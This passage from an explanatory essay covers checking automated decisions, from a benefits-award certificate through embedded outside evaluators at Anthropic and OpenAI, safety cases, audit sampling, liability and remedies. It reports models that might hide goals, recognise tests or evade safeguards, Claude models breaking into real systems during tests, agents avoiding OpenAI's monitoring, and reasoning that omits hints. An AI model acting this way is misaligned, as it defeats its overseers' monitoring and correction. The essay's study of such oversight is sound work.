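| Award | £200 + £100 − £66 | £234 |

A short program can now do the kernel's job. It takes the facts from the certificate, applies the published rules and confirms that the award is £234. It should calculate the award from the complete set of rules, because every step listed in a certificate could be correct and an extra payment could still be missing. A benefits charity could write its own version, so the woman wouldn't have to trust the office. No caseworker needs to check the arithmetic. The AI may also know the rules and her file much better than the caseworker does, and that can only help her, since she would have received £192 if it hadn't found the invoice.

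The program cannot check whether the coded rule matches the law. Suppose the programmer wrote "more than half the week" instead of "at least half". Parents whose children spend alternate weeks with each of them would lose £50 a child, and every certificate would still pass. This is the same problem as a misstated theorem. Lawyers should compare the code with the law before the office uses it, and an appeal body needs the power to correct the code as well as rerun a case.

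A person also needs to check the facts. The payslip may include a one-off bonus, or the school may have an old address for one of the children. The certificate makes these mistakes easier to challenge because the woman can see which record produced which number. The office should also generate its letter to her directly from the certificate, because a separate explanation written by the AI could differ from the calculation, just as OpenAI's written and formal Navier–Stokes proofs may differ.

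The word "reasonable" leaves room for discretion. If an officer decides that only £40 of the childcare cost was reasonable, the reduction rises to £84 and the award falls to £216. The certificate can record who made that decision and why, but no program can show that £40 was right. The woman needs a human review or an appeal to challenge that decision, and the reviewer can concentrate on the childcare because the rest of the calculation is no longer in doubt. Once the reviewer decides, the program can work out the new award immediately.

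Lawmakers could remove the discretion by capping childcare costs at £25 a week for each child. Anyone could then recompute the entire award from agreed facts, and the woman would get £222. But a nurse who works nights and has to pay far more for childcare would get no allowance for the extra cost, and nobody could make an exception.

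## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: checking the system instead of each decision

People can find out how often a decision-making system is wrong, or examine how its developer built and monitors it, even when no program can check the individual decisions, such as whether £40 is a reasonable amount for childcare or whether a tenant will pay her rent. Green wanted agencies to do this before they adopt an algorithm. Colorado dropped most of this from its 2026 law.

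In late 2026, two AI developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. The evaluators mostly study whether a model might pursue goals its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors. They don't look for wrongly refused benefits, but their work is still a useful test of system-level oversight because they examine some of the most capable systems in existence. Anyone examining a benefits agency's software in the same way would have to settle similar questions about access, pay and publication.

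### Who sees what, and who may publish

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, so its behaviour in the test may not predict what it does elsewhere.

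On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six METR staff have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

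OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Most of what Anthropic's risk team can see |
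| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, and many transcripts |
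| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

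Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

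OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the evaluators are credible.

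### METR's review of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one large claim into smaller claims that an outsider can examine separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised much like one. To argue that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it makes eight claims, including these:

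- The models probably cannot do much serious harm without anyone noticing.
- They are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to discover and that affects most of what they do.
- If some misalignment exists, Anthropic's safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe.

A reviewer has to ask whether the failure of one such claim would cause the others to fail, as well as whether each claim is true. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires a model to have hidden goals, to be capable of acting on them secretly, and to get past the safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance. If these conditions are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But a model that can hide its goals from testers may also be good at evading safeguards. If all three conditions always occur together, the risk is 10 per cent.

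METR's review of this argument appeared five days after Anthropic's announcement, but the reviewers had worked under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

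Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

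The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but relied mostly on one part of its argument, that the models aren't yet able to do much harm in secret. That part weakens as models improve. A more capable model needs a different argument, and the review gives little reason to think that one was ready.

METR had reacted similarly to an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models at the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and, through a process failure, had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

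In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It had far more evidence for this review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and benchmarks.

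METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Different ways of analysing the main benchmark data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. An outsider cannot easily choose between them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A British parliamentary committee asked to see that evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public and even Parliament must therefore mostly trust METR's judgement, much as a patient trusts a doctor's reading of a scan. However, METR can disclose when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended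 on the redacted material.

### What a clean sample proves

Many systems that make decisions about people are easier to test than a model's hidden goals. For example, a benefits office can carefully check a random sample of past decisions.

Suppose the office checks *n* decisions and finds no mistakes. If the software's true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-p)^n$. The office can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any error rate that would make a clean sample less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out is the one that satisfies

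$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 3,000 checks find no mistakes, the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If they find one, the limit rises to about 0.16 per cent.

The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions, so 3,000 checks are enough even if the office makes 3 million decisions a year. At an hour each, two people could finish them in about a year. But an error rate of 0.1 per cent would still affect 3,000 people, and a sample with no errors in it wouldn't identify any of them.

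The calculation also assumes that the checker knows the right answer. Suppose she recognises only a share *d* of the software's errors, the same quantity as in the condition for a doctor's overrides. A clean sample then shows only that

$$p<\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If she recognises half of the errors, 3,000 clean checks show that the error rate is below 0.2 per cent. If she recognises one in twenty, they show only that it is below 2 per cent. If she makes all the mistakes the software makes, she can't learn anything about the error rate from a clean sample. She might also mark right answers wrong, as the physicists did with GPT-6 Astra. The office could estimate *d*, the share of errors she recognises, by planting known errors, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

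Checking a sample of decisions works best when a later result, such as a biopsy or a blood sugar reading, shows whether the decision was right, because reviewers then don't need better judgment than the system. It is harder when the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out, as when a landlord refuses a tenant and never learns whether they would have paid the rent.

A large property company could find out by experiment how many of the applicants its software rejects would have paid their rent. Suppose the software would reject 10,000 applicants in a year, and the company accepts 300 of them at random. If 90 of the 300 pay reliably, about 30 per cent of the rejections were mistakes, give or take 5 points. The company would lose money on the tenants who don't pay. A court could hardly run the same experiment with defendants it considers dangerous.

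Averages can hide a group that the software treats badly. If 1 per cent of claimants have a rare illness, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 cases shows only that the error rate for that group is below about 10 per cent. The office would have to sample the group separately, and it would need a new sample whenever it changed the model.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding very rare disasters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If each incident filled one transcript, a random sample of 3,000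 would have had about one chance in 40,000 of including any of them.

Anthropic instead scanned everything for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. This covers far more transcripts, but it will still miss any kind of misconduct that Claude cannot recognise in another Claude model. An earlier search had covered 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic discovered the set only while gathering material to share with METR. Preparing for an outside check can therefore expose a mistake before the check begins.

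### Audits, approval before release, and liability

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit these evaluators, but laws can require outside checks. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and audits begin in 2028. An auditor can look for process failures, such as gaps in records or monitoring that did not run, and compare what the company did with what it promised.

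Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major AI proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set the strictest approval rule, requiring developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model.

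METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but that the company had not shown this convincingly. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can keep using a model after a review like that, but a regulator that required convincing evidence would have to refuse approval. Such a requirement could also block a safe and useful model, such as a diagnostic system that outperforms doctors, because nobody yet knows how to prove that it is safe.

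Liability instead lets the developer release the system first and makes it pay afterward for the harm the system does. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the injured person usually has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, which is very hard if not even the developer can explain why the model acted as it did. Under strict liability, she has to show that the system caused the harm, but not which step in its reasoning was faulty. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such a rule might not help the mother with the flooded kitchen, because the agent that misdescribed the damage was her own.

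Liability also gives the developer, who knows the system best, a reason to improve it. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year, gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, and each mistake costs someone £2,000. If the developer pays for all 1,000 mistakes, it pays £2 million, and halving the error rate saves it £1 million a year. If only one victim in ten realises what happened and claims, halving the error rate saves only £100,000. So liability still depends on notice, and it works much better for a crashed car than for a wrongly rejected job application. It also does little to deter a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

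### Evaluators who know less than the model

The competence gap affects evaluators too. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities METR tests are getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

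This objection is strong against an evaluator who claims to know that a model has no hidden goals, but weaker against one who checks something more specific. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how, before the November agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began, and they didn't have to be more capable than OpenAI's most capable models to find that gap. OpenAI now monitors these runs for those models.

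Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases its whole design on specific claims, which the developer makes and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute. At OpenAI, one claim is that models have not attempted to subvert their developer during internal use. A single transcript that clearly shows an attempt would refute it, and an evaluator can recognise such a transcript without knowing how to build the model. Confirming the claim is much harder, because a search that finds nothing may have missed something. Another claim is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Experiments give some reason to doubt this, because models in them did not mention hints that had changed their answers.

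Evaluators can also use AI. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment, but a model from the family being assessed is a questionable choice of independent reviewer. A model from another developer would be better, for the same reason that the man with the bad back should not let the agency supply his advocate.

### Access that the company can withdraw

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. He also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its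 supervisors.

METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, so its published reviews don't seem biased in the company's favour. But Gyges's point about authority would hold even if everyone at METR were impartial. Anthropic had already shown that access depends on its consent when it declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

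Being paid by a company also makes an evaluator dependent on it. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

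Publishing refusals, as Transluce plans to do, makes a refusal embarrassing but doesn't produce the missing evidence. A legal right of access would do more. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Government evaluators would have their own difficulties, including hiring people who understand the models. But if the law allowed it, they could show redacted evidence to a court or a parliamentary committee without asking the company first.

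### What a wronged person could claim

Even an excellent audit doesn't give an individual a way to challenge a decision. If an audit finds that 2 per cent of the refusals made by an agency's software are wrong, a man who was wrongly refused a benefit still doesn't have it. He cannot ask the auditor to reopen his case, and the auditor may never have looked at it. The job seekers in the hiring experiment seem to have recognised the difference, since they valued a right of appeal more than twice as highly as an independent audit.

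An audit can help him if the law requires the agency to apply the findings to individual cases. If auditors found that the software had misread a certain kind of medical report, for example, the agency would have to find everyone whose file contained one, tell them, and decide their cases again. Nobody would have to complain first, so this would also reach people who never suspected a mistake.

Helping people is harder when the auditors know how many decisions were wrong but not which ones. In the property company's experiment, about 30 per cent of the applicants it refused would have paid reliably. If a wrongful refusal costs someone £2,000 on average, the company could pay every refused applicant £600, which is 30 per cent of that. The total would roughly match the harm it had caused, and it would pay less if it made fewer mistakes. But the reliable tenants would get less than a third of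 what they had lost, and the other applicants would be compensated for a correct decision.

Full compensation is fairer where later events reveal who was wronged. A patient whose cancer an AI missed can point to the eventual diagnosis, and a no-fault fund could pay her without deciding whether the AI, the hospital or the developer had reasoned badly. She would still need to know that an AI had read her scan, and money cannot give her back the months when treatment might have worked better. Nor will £600 house a family, so a refused tenant also needs someone who can correct a false record and offer her the next flat.
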